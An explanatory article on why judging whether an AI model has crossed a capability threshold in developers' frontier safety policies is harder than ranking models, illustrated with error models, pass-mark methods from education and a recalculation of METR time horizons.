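# Why forecasting whether a capability threshold is crossed is harder than ranking models

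## What is a capability threshold, and how does judging it differ from ranking?

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer's own rules call for stronger safeguards or some other action. The standard example is the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon; other thresholds concern hacking, or AI that can do AI research. Developers publish these rules in frontier safety policies, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if those abilities appear. Individual policies go by names such as responsible scaling policy, preparedness framework or frontier AI framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first such policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve policies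 as of December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds.

These policies began as voluntary promises, but lawmakers have started to rely on them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and fines them up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

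Someone then has to judge whether a given model has reached a given level. This yes-or-no judgement is the verdict. It can be harder to reach than a ranking, although it sounds simpler because it concerns only one model. From the same test results, evaluators are often quite sure which of two models is more capable but quite unsure whether either has crossed a threshold.

### From a threat to a safeguard

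The people who write a policy start from a threat model, which describes a plausible way an AI model could lead to a catastrophe. For example, a criminal group could use a model to break into the control systems of a power grid. The threshold is what a model would have to be able to do to make that possible. Google DeepMind derives its thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels, this way, as "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to cause the harm.

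Evaluators mostly can't test the ability itself, since no developer will let a novice try to make a weapon. They instead use indicator tests, which are measurable tasks or benchmarks (fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule) that stand in for the ability in the threshold. For the power grid, these might be hacking exercises in a sealed-off network. People weigh the results and judge whether the model has crossed the threshold. If they judge that it has, this triggers safeguards, such as filters on what users can get from the model or tighter security to prevent theft of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Stelling and colleagues describe the link between verdict and safeguards as an "if-then" relationship. If a measure of risk reaches a set level, the developer must bring its protections up to a matching level, and should pause development or deployment if it cannot.

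The weakest step in judging a threshold is the one from test results to verdict, because the verdict can't be read directly off a score. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. It also used what it knew about trends and earlier models, and ran a small number of its own tests over ten business days. Inside Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic concedes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

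### The wording of three thresholds

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Its first threshold covers AI systems that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. A higher threshold covers systems that could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind. Anthropic calls these thresholds CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the reports it publishes alongside its models.

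Older material describes Anthropic's thresholds in terms of "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs. Anthropic still uses the term for protections already in place, such as ASL-3, but no longer uses it to fix the safeguards for future abilities, because it found a specific list of controls "overly rigid". For future abilities, it instead describes the argument a developer should be able to make about its risks. The policy also separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following the industry-wide standard unilaterally. Its if-then commitments are therefore looser than in 2023 about what must happen once a threshold is crossed.

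OpenAI's policy is version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting it in August 2026. Each area of risk has two levels. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capability as capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as capability that could open new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a High model must have adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI means to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" across many well-defended real systems with no human help. (A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers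 do not yet know about.) A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

Google DeepMind uses more abstract wording in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, as reproduced in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A model reaches the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add "expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

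Whether a model crosses these thresholds depends on what "significantly", "many" and "severe" mean, which test scores don't establish. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve developers below 25% on how well they define the risk they are willing to accept, and single out words like "severe" and "acceptable" that come with no measurable condition. By contrast, some laws set thresholds at an amount of training compute, which a developer can check by counting operations.

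A capability threshold that includes a number still requires judgment. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can be met in two ways. The first is if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The second is if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, and automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause. In the policy's example, if effective computing scale (hardware growth multiplied by gains in algorithms) normally grows 9-fold in a year, a doubled rate means roughly 81-fold growth, or two years' growth in one. To apply this second test, someone has to determine the normal rate and decide how much of any speed-up comes from automation rather than extra staff or chips.

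### Ruling in, ruling out, and "cannot rule out"

Ruling a threshold in means showing that a model has crossed it. This requires demonstrating the dangerous ability, or something so close to it that the difference hardly matters. A high score on a virology quiz is not enough, because a model may know the textbook material and still be of little help to a novice in a lab. For OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity, a convincing demonstration would be a series of working exploits against a range of hardened systems, produced without human guidance. Failures on other tests would not undo this result, because the model would already have shown the ability.

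To rule a threshold out, evaluators must show that a model would not cross it no matter who used it, even with better prompts, better tools, more attempts or more computing power. Nobody can test all of these conditions. Evaluators therefore choose an easier step that the threat requires, work hard to get the model to perform it (a process called elicitation), and show that it still fails. For example, a model that cannot exploit a badly defended server will not get through a hardened one. Failure at a necessary step is evidence that the model lacks the whole ability, but success leaves the question open and removes the evaluators' best argument that the model has not crossed the threshold.

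"Cannot rule out" describes the evidence. The model may be far over the threshold, or well below it when the available tests are too easy to show that. OpenAI used the phrase on 7 August 2026 about Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explained that the company could not rule out the Critical level based on preliminary evaluations and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Less than four weeks later, further evaluations gave it the additional evidence it needed to conclude that Astra had reached the threshold, and it announced the result in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

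Evaluators may still judge that a model has not crossed a threshold when their tests can no longer establish this. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to find a quick upper limit to the model's abilities. It did not find one, and concluded that it would have to build more hard tasks to get a limit from testing alone. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based on other evidence, including that the model looked roughly on trend. Anthropic (2026) had described the same difficulty in February, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research-automation threshold it used at the time. It said that confidently ruling out a crossing was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

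### How people rank models

Evaluators have several instruments for comparing models, and none of them needs a definition of danger.

The most direct way to rank models is the head-to-head vote. A website shows a visitor two answers to the same request from two unnamed models, and the visitor picks the better one. A formula borrowed from chess ratings turns thousands of these votes into a score for each model. On the usual scale, a model with a lead of $d$ points wins a vote with probability $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$, so a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 1,000 points to every model would leave each prediction unchanged. A rating of this kind therefore cannot by itself show that a model is good enough, or dangerous enough, for anything in particular.

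A benchmark score is usually the share of a fixed set of problems that a model solves. The problems chosen determine what 0% and 100% mean, so 80% on hard problems and 80% on easy ones reflect different levels of ability.

A capability index combines many benchmarks into one number. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. The ECI's method assigns each model an ability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which is how steeply scores rise as ability passes that difficulty. It chooses the values that together best reproduce all the known scores. Two models can be placed on the same scale even if they were never run on the same benchmark, as long as enough other results link them. As with vote ratings, the zero point and the size of a unit are conventions.

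METR's time horizon comes closer to an absolute measure. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people took. The horizon is the task length at which the curve passes a chosen probability of success, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours (the model may need only minutes). Hours of human work are meaningful outside the test, but someone still has to argue how long a horizon a model would need to take over a research team's work or break into a power grid.

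A developer can know which of two models is more capable without knowing whether either one crosses a threshold. In a hypothetical case, a developer gives two models, Alder and Birch, the same 100 hacking exercises with the same tools. Both solve 65 of them. Birch alone solves another 20 and Alder alone another 3, for totals of 85 and 68. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in 2,000 such comparisons, so the developer can safely rank Birch higher on this kind of work.

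Now the developer asks whether either model can break into well-defended real systems unaided. One of its experts thinks that any model able to solve 60 of the exercises could break in with good tools. Another puts the figure at 95, because real networks have defenders who notice intruders. Both models have crossed the threshold if it is 60, and neither has if it is 95. More runs of the same exercises would make the scores of 68 and 85 more precise but would not settle the experts' disagreement. If the exercises track the ability that matters, the ranking does rule out Alder having crossed the threshold when Birch has not.

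METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above" Fable 5.1, another Claude model, on tasks whose results a checker can verify. METR thought Mythos 5.2 probably couldn't fully automate AI research, but it was uncertain.

A developer can also judge whether a new model crosses a threshold by comparing it with a model already judged. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places that model below CB-2 partly because its results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1 and it shared several weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below the threshold. This is reasonable, but any mistake in the first judgement can also make the second wrong, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 says the company held the first judgement "with some uncertainty".

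### Crossing, timing and declaration

"Forecasting a threshold" can refer to any of three questions. The first is whether a model has crossed the threshold, which depends on what the model can do, whether or not anyone has found out.

To predict when a model will cross a capability threshold, a forecaster needs to estimate both where the threshold lies and how fast models are improving. Uncertainty about where it lies makes the date uncertain too. If an index rises 15 points a year and two experts place the threshold 10 points apart, their dates will differ by eight months even if they agree about the trend.

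Whether a developer declares a threshold met depends on its caution, its procedures and the current text of its policy, as well as on its models. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July. The July text settled that a constant or slowing overall pace would not count, even if Anthropic estimated that progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. That edit alone could have decided a bet on whether Anthropic would declare the threshold met. A developer can also base a declaration on models that don't exist yet, as Anthropic did in November 2026 when it declared this threshold met because of models it expected to build. In a system card dated one day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model had not met the threshold, as Zinner noted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

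Outsiders mostly see companies' declarations. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research institute, welcomed the regular risk reports that Anthropic now promises but noted that they still rest largely on self-reporting. A forecaster who predicts a crossing can usually check the prediction only against the company's announcement.

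## Why is a comparison of two models often surer than a verdict on one?

Alder and Birch, the two hypothetical models from the hacking example, took the same 100 exercises. If those exercises were too easy, both models scored too high, but Birch still scored higher than Alder. If someone used Birch's score to judge whether it could break into a real network, though, the full error would affect that judgment.

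A comparison of two models is often surer than a verdict on one because errors that affect both models equally cancel. But chance affects two models' scores in a comparison and only one in a verdict, so the verdict is easier when the test is good and the threshold is precisely located.

### Shared error and own error

A simple model of measurement shows when each case holds. Write a model's score as

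$$x = \theta + S + E$$

where $\theta$ is its true ability, $S$ is the shared error and $E$ is the model's own error. The shared error is the same for every model that takes the test, as when the problems are too easy or the marking is too lenient. The own error differs from model to model, as when one of them has a lucky run or a tool crashes halfway through its attempt. Suppose both kinds of error are independent, average out at zero and follow the normal bell curve. Their standard deviations, which measure their typical size, are $s$ for the shared error and $e$ for each model's own error.

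Take two models whose true abilities lie $d$ points apart. Subtracting one score from the other leaves $d + E_1 - E_2$, and $S$ is gone. The variances (squared standard deviations) of the two own errors add up to $2e^2$, so the difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,e$. Evaluators get the order right with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}\,e}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations above its mean.

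Now take one model that lies $d$ points from a threshold. Nothing cancels, so both errors remain, and the chance of the right verdict is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\right)$$

With $d=6$, $e=3$ and $s=8$, evaluators order the two models correctly 92% of the time and reach the right verdict 76% of the time. The 76% assumes they know exactly where on the scale the danger begins. If they are unsure of that point, with a standard deviation $u$ of 5 points, then $u^2$ is added to the other terms under the square root and the chance of a right verdict drops to 73%.

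With a perfect test and a known line, $s$ and $u$ are both zero. The verdict is then right 98% of the time, against an unchanged 92% for the comparison. At equal distances, the verdict is harder only if

$$s^2+u^2>e^2$$

In words, shared error and uncertainty about the threshold must together exceed a single model's own error. The numbers are illustrative, but the condition doesn't depend on them. The table keeps $e$ at 3 and varies the distance.

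| Distance (points) | Right order | Right verdict, $s=8$, $u=0$ | Right verdict, $s=8$, $u=5$ | Right verdict, $s=0$, $u=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 55% | 54% | 63% |
| 3 | 76% | 64% | 62% | 84% |
| 6 | 92% | 76% | 73% | 98% |
| 12 | 99.8% | 92% | 89% | over 99.9% |

Rankings of closely matched models are not very reliable either. Two models one point apart are ranked correctly only 59% of the time. A verdict on a model far from the threshold, however, can be nearly certain. With $s=8$ and $u=5$, a verdict on a model 14 points from the threshold is as sure as a comparison of two models 6 points apart.

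More testing improves rankings much more than threshold verdicts. Suppose evaluators run each model many more times and cut the error specific to each model from 3 points to 1. If two models are 6 points apart, the chance of ranking them correctly rises from 92% to 99.999%. If a model is 6 points from the threshold, the chance of a correct verdict rises only from 73% to 74%, because repeating a test that is too easy doesn't make it harder.

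In practice nobody knows the distance $d$, so evaluators have to infer it from a score, say 6 points over the threshold. If they had no view of the model's ability beforehand, the same arithmetic gives a 73% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. Other evidence, such as the trend in earlier models, would change that figure.

Real tests can also break the statistical model's assumptions. A flaw rarely shifts every model's score by the same amount. Leaked test questions, for example, may help one developer's model and not another's. Any part of an error that differs between models counts as own error, and comparing the models doesn't cancel it. Some errors also don't average out to zero, since weak elicitation can only lower scores.

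### Giving both models the same questions

Evaluators can get some of this cancellation deliberately by giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers one by one, which statisticians call a paired comparison. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works out how much this helps when evaluating language models. It treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger hypothetical pool, and a model's score on one question as its average score on that question, $x$, plus random variation.

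If models A and B each answer their own sample of $n$ questions, the variance of the gap between their average scores is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_A)+\mathrm{Var}(s_B)}{n}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are their scores on single questions. If both answer the same $n$ questions, the variance falls by

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_A,x_B)}{n}$$

The covariance $\mathrm{Cov}(x_A,x_B)$ is positive when the two models tend to do badly on the same questions. In Miller's example, each model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correlation between the two models' scores is 0.5. Pairing then cuts the variance of the measured gap by a third without changing the gap itself. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that an analysis without the covariance counts the variation between easy and hard tasks twice.

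The comparison of Alder and Birch was paired. Both models attempted the same 100 exercises, and the odds of one in 2,000 came only from the exercises on which they differed. If they had faced separate sets of 100, the same totals would have been weaker evidence, because Birch might have drawn the easier set. Equal models would then produce a gap that large about once in 250 comparisons.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports how large a gap between two models must be to reach the usual standard of statistical significance on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of the problems, the gap must be 11 percentage points in an unpaired comparison and 8 in a paired one. Combining pairing with averaging over many attempts at each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

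These results fit the error model closely. If both models' scores are equally noisy, the covariance between them plays the part of $s^2$, and their correlation is

$$\rho=\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

If the threshold's location is known exactly, the condition $s^2>e^2$ means that the correlation between the two models' scores is above one half. Wang's rule of thumb for many benchmarks is that the paired difference between two models is about as noisy as one model's score, which implies a correlation of about one half. So in an ordinary single run, noise from the questions and answers makes a verdict on one model about as hard as a comparison of two, provided the model is as far from the threshold as the two models are from each other. Averaging over repeated attempts makes the comparison surer than the verdict. On HumanEval, it leaves a standard error of 1 to 2 points on the paired difference,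 while the unpaired figures imply about 3 points on a single score.

Question noise is therefore a weak reason to expect verdicts to be much harder than comparisons. The larger error that models share arises when the imaginary pool of questions is the wrong one. A quiz of 10,000 virology questions has a tiny standard error, but that error only describes how well the quiz estimates performance on more virology questions. It leaves out the gap between answering quiz questions and helping a novice in practice, which no formula can recover from the scores. Miller remarks that a model's score on a given test usually has no inherent meaning and makes sense mainly when compared with other models' scores.

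Error bars can even understate the noise, because questions often come in groups. A model that misreads a passage of text, for example, will miss several questions about it at once. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading-comprehension test. A hundred hacking exercises built on ten networks would have the same problem.

### Does "order is easier than value" prove the point?

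A theorem from engineering seems to give a more general reason to favour rankings. Ordinal optimization is a way to choose among many designs, such as factory layouts, when each simulation of a design gives a noisy result. It goes back to Ho, Sreenivas and Vakili's *Ordinal optimization of DEDS* (1992). A later textbook chapter, *Ordinal Optimization Fundamentals*, states its first principle as "Order is easier than Value". If you hold a box in each hand, you can usually tell which is heavier, even when the difference is slight, but you would struggle to say by how much.

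Under the theorem, the error in an estimated value shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of simulation runs, while the chance of putting designs in the wrong order falls exponentially in $n$. The chapter credits the first result of this type to Dai in 1996.

Suppose two designs differ by 1 point and a single run has noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. After 100 runs of each, each estimate has a standard error of 0.3 points, and the chance of ranking the two in the wrong order is about 1 in 110. After 400 runs of each, the standard error has only halved, to 0.15 points, but the chance of the wrong order has fallen to about 1 in 800,000.

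A verdict, however, requires knowing only which side of a line the value lies on, not the value itself. Like ordering, it depends on the sign of a difference. The theorem compares ordering with estimation, so it doesn't show that ordering is easier than a verdict.

Its proof actually starts from the fixed line. The chapter first takes a single design with true mean $\mu$ and any constant $a$ above it, and uses a standard inequality, the Chernoff bound, to show that

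$$P(\text{average of } n \text{ runs} \geq a) \leq e^{-n\beta}$$

for some positive $\beta$. That is already a statement about ending up on the wrong side of a line. The chapter then gets the result about order from it. Two designs can only swap places if at least one of their averages strays by half the gap between them or more, and the bound makes each such stray exponentially unlikely.

If the noise in each run is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance of a wrong verdict falls roughly like $e^{-nd^2/(2\sigma^2)}$ and the chance of a wrong order like $e^{-nd^2/(4\sigma^2)}$. The verdict's exponent is twice as large because a verdict uses only one noisy average, while a ranking compares two. In the example above, 100 runs would put a design on the wrong side of a known line 1 point away about once in 2,300 tries, and would give the wrong order about once in 110.

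Work on a related problem suggests the same. In *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016) study how best to allocate a fixed number of noisy measurements across several options. They call picking the best options a "contest" and finding those above a set level an "exam". They prove that the chance of a mistake with their exam method falls exponentially with the number of measurements, and that no method can do better except in the constants. The rate depends on how far the options' true values are from the set level. If every distance halves, the same reliability takes about four times as many measurements. When the highest true value is known in advance, their exam method can also find the single best option.

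Both sets of results assume that the threshold is known exactly and that the noise averages out over repeated runs. In the error model, this means that $s$ and $u$ are zero, which is the case where a verdict on one model is surer than a comparison of two.

Engineers have a second reason to trust rankings, and it carries over better to AI. They often work with crude simulations, and if a simulation overestimates every design's performance by the same amount, the best design still ranks first. The estimates are still wrong, so any verdict that depends on them is unreliable. The ranking holds because the shared error cancels when designs are compared, which doesn't depend on the exponential rate.

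A verdict on one model is often less sure because there is no reference known to be at the threshold to compare it with. Most people couldn't tell by lifting a box whether it is over an airline's 23 kg limit. With a 23 kg weight in the other hand, they could tell about as well as they can compare any two boxes.

### Scales and anchors

A ranking stays the same under any change of scale that preserves order. If we express the scores as odds, Alder's 68 exercises and Birch's 85 become about 2.1 to 1 and 5.7 to 1, and Birch is still ahead. Birch also stays ahead if we square the scores or take their logarithms.

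Converting scores to odds doesn't affect whether a model crosses a threshold either, provided the threshold is converted too. A threshold of 80 exercises out of 100, for example, becomes odds of 4 to 1. Setting the threshold is harder. Evaluators can rank two models from the test results alone, but to set a capability threshold they also have to find out what score indicates that a model can do something in the real world, such as break into well-defended companies.

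Measuring temperature required the same work. An unmarked tube of mercury shows which of two pans of milk is hotter. To know whether either is hot enough to kill bacteria, someone must mark the tube against fixed points, such as melting ice and boiling water, and heat bacteria to find the temperature at which they die. For AI, the equivalent of heating the bacteria would be to let people attempt the harm and count how often they succeed. Evaluators can only run safer substitutes, so $u$ is hard to shrink.

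A well-understood model can serve as an anchor, much like the 23 kg weight. Suppose evaluators know an older model's position relative to the threshold to within a standard deviation of 4 points, from evidence other than the test. If they give both models the test and work from the difference, the shared error cancels. What remains is two own errors plus the uncertainty about the older model:

$$\sqrt{2e^2+4^2}\approx 5.8$$

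For a new model 6 points from the threshold, comparison with an earlier model that already has a verdict raises the chance of a correct verdict from 73% to 85%. Anthropic compared Claude Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1 in this way. But if the earlier verdict came from the same kind of test, it still contains the error that the two models' results share.

Predicting when a model will cross a threshold depends on the distances between scores, which are less robust than their order. Suppose Birch came out a year after Alder and the threshold is 95 exercises. Birch solved 17 more exercises than Alder and is 10 short of the threshold, so a straight line reaches it about seven months after Birch's release. On a scale that uses the logarithm of the odds, a common choice in test theory, a straight line takes about fifteen months. Both scales put Alder, Birch and the threshold in the same order, and the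 scores don't show which scale future progress will fit.

Rescaling the final score does not change a ranking, but if that score averages several benchmarks, rescaling each benchmark first can reverse the order. For example, a model that scores 90% and 50% on two tests averages 70%, which places it behind a model that scores 72% on both. If evaluators average the logarithms of the odds instead, the first model leads. When models have uneven abilities, their ranking on a combined index therefore depends partly on the formula.

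### Pass marks in education

Schools have dealt with the same distinction for decades. During the Second World War the American psychologist Robert Glaser tested bomber-crew trainees by comparing each one's score with those of earlier trainees. This method, called norm-referenced measurement, works well for choosing the best applicants when places are few. Glaser later promoted teaching materials that brought nearly every student close to a perfect score, so teachers learned very little from comparing students' scores. In 1963 he proposed criterion-referenced measurement, which relates a score to a clearly described skill or body of knowledge.

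James Popham, who developed the idea of criterion-referenced measurement with T. R. Husek in 1969, gives the example of a pupil who spells 90% of a set of hard words correctly (*Criterion-Referenced Measurement*, ASCD, 2014). Depending on how other pupils did, that score could put the pupil at the 98th percentile or the 30th, and a teacher couldn't tell from either percentile whether the pupil has mastered the words. Popham stresses that "norm-referenced" and "criterion-referenced" describe what people infer from a score, not the test itself, so one set of results can support both kinds of inference. AI evaluators make both when they use the same benchmarks to rank models and judge thresholds.

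A criterion-referenced score doesn't need a pass mark. "Can spell 90% of these words" is informative on its own, and whether 90% is enough is a separate decision. Gene Glass, an American education researcher, argued in *Standards and Criteria* (1976) that the field had confused the two. According to Glass, Glaser meant a continuum from no proficiency to perfect performance, and others, including Popham and Husek, turned the "criterion" into a cut-off. Popham concedes that both early papers were unclear on this point. Capability thresholds depend on the cut-off, which Glass thought nobody could justify.

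Examiners have developed careful procedures for setting a pass mark. Under Nedelsky's method, from 1954, instructors cross out the answers on a multiple-choice test that the weakest passing student should recognise as wrong. If four options remain, that student has a one-in-four chance of getting the question right. Adding up these chances over all the questions gives a starting point for the pass mark. Under Ebel's method, judges sort the questions by difficulty and relevance and assign each category an expected success rate. Under Angoff's method, judges directly estimate how likely a minimally acceptable person is to answer each question correctly.

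Glass reports a 1976 experiment by Andrews and Hecht, who had the same eight judges apply two of these methods to the same 180-question professional exam. Ebel's method put the pass mark at 69% of questions correct, and Nedelsky's put it at 46%. On rough assumptions about the spread of scores, Glass estimated that 7% of candidates would pass under the first and 63% under the second, though the candidates' ranking would be the same under both. In the error model, this difference is a large $u$, and it arose even though the judges were experts who knew the exam well and the profession already existed. People who set thresholds for AI have to imagine a novice working with a model on a weapon.

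The exams also provide a clear example of shared error. Glass describes two reading-test items that measure the same narrow skill, recognising a vowel followed by "r". Among second-graders, 88% correctly picked out "girl", but only 56% picked out "firm". A rule such as "8 out of 10 correct" would be much harder to meet on a test full of words like "firm" than on one full of words like "girl", though both tests would fit the same description of the skill.

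Glass concluded that cut-offs are arbitrary and that educators should make them less arbitrary or find other uses for test data. He compared minimal competence to the "minimal lethal dose", which toxicologists had abandoned because no exact dose separates survival from death. The comparison fits AI risk well, since a slightly more capable model presumably makes an attack slightly more likely to succeed. If so, part of $u$ would remain even with perfect knowledge, because there would be no exact threshold to find.

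His argument is weaker against using cut-offs to make decisions. The two pass marks in the experiment give different results only for candidates who scored between 46% and 69%. Someone with 30% would fail under both, and someone with 90% would pass. Similarly, the arbitrariness of a capability threshold matters only for models that fall within the range where reasonable people would draw the line.

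Some pass marks avoid the problem by relying on a ranking. California set the pass mark for its high school proficiency exam at the median score of graduating seniors. That gives a definite line, but it marks proficiency only if the median senior is proficient.

Even with an agreed pass mark, any test that is less than perfectly reliable will fail some people who should pass and pass some who should fail (Rudner, 2001, *Computing the Expected Proportions of Misclassified Examinees*). These mistakes are most frequent close to the mark. With the errors assumed earlier, a model 1 point from the threshold gets the right verdict 54% of the time. Developers can't avoid such cases by waiting, because when abilities rise in small steps from one release to the next, some model will land close to the threshold.

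## How much do rankings and verdicts move when the measurement changes?

People use METR's time horizons both to rank models and to judge how long a task a given model can handle, so the same data can show how much rankings and verdicts each depend on the measurement method. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), METR recalculated the horizons in many other ways, most of which it considers about as reasonable as its usual method. If a developer had set a capability threshold at a horizon of 8 hours, several of these recalculations would have changed the verdict on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon of any model METR had measured by then.

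### From task results to a time horizon

METR's suite had about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a person about a second, and the longest take between 20 and 30 hours. For most tasks, METR measured length as the geometric mean of the times skilled people took when they succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR used an expert's estimate for the other 29%.

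Each model attempts each task several times, typically eight, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a separate curve to each model's results. The curve gives the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time $t$:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon, since a task of length $h$ makes the exponent zero and the chance of success one half. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Some users care more about reliability and look at the 80% horizon, which is $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

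METR tests how much a horizon depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite by building new suites at random from the real one. It draws task families, then tasks within them, then attempts, and refits the curve to each new suite. The resulting horizons often spread over a factor of two in each direction, and METR publishes this spread as a confidence interval. METR thinks the selection of tasks matters more than any choice about the analysis.

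Changes in the analysis can also affect the results. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, an extra penalty term that had made every curve slightly too flat. The correction cut recent models' estimated time horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and an 8-hour line

After that correction, METR put the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. The table shows how other choices change this figure. Where METR gives only a percentage change, the table applies it to the matching figure.

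| Choice | 50% horizon | Side of an 8-hour line |
|---|---|---|
| METR's usual method | 11 h 59 min | Above |
| No task counts as longer than 8 hours | 10 h 10 min to 10 h 50 min | Above |
| Every task under 15 minutes counts as a success | about 9 h | Above |
| All models share one slope | about 8 h 20 min | Above |
| The lowest of the alternative curves | about 7 h 50 min | Below |
| A correction for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | Below |
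| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | Below |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min | Below |

Counterintuitively, crediting the model with *more* successes on tasks under 15 minutes lowers its horizon by a quarter. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real models occasionally fail them. The fitting method penalises a failure ten times as heavily if the curve gave it a 1 in 1,000 chance as it does if the curve gave it an even chance. The fit reduces this penalty by flattening the whole curve. Because there are no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the other end, the flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Counting the short-task failures as successes makes the curve steep again, which lowers the horizon.

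METR tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve. It compared them by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting the curve to the rest and checking how well the curve predicted results on the omitted family. The version in which all models share one slope predicted best, and it puts Opus 4.6 only about 20 minutes above the line.

The largest change comes from leaving out the 34 tasks that METR has made public, which developers could in principle have trained on. This lowers the horizon by 40%, and nearly all of the fall comes from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research engineering tasks. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had never succeeded at one of them and had succeeded in a quarter to a half of its attempts at three others. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time at three of these four and 86% of the time at the fourth. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and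 METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is just very good at optimisation problems, which RE-Bench consists of. The figure without the public tasks is therefore not obviously better, and if the threshold concerned AI research, the RE-Bench tasks would be among the most important to keep.

Noise in the human times is harder to deal with. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by people fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are likely to contain upward errors, so those tasks are probably a bit shorter than recorded, which exaggerates the horizons of the strongest models. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the data, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggests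 that the horizon for Opus 4.6 should be 25–40% lower under the usual curve. METR puts little weight on the exact figure, because adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

Reporting only "above" or "below" makes these results look more contradictory than they are. If the 95% interval around the published horizon of 12 hours extends a factor of two each way, it runs from 6 to 24 hours and includes every figure in the table but the last. If the uncertainty also follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and there is no other evidence about the model, the published figure implies an 87% chance that the true horizon is above 8 hours. With the same relative interval, that chance is 63% for a figure of 9 hours and 38% for a figure of 7 hours 11 minutes, so the choice of tasks changes a fairly confident "above"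 to a hesitant "below".

Where the threshold is set matters as much as the method. Every figure in the table is between 4 and 16 hours, so none of these choices would have changed the verdict at a 4-hour or 16-hour threshold. A verdict at 8 hours would have required more precision than the measurements have. In January, METR (2026) had published a warning from one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors that many people overstate this precision.

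### Do the models change places too?

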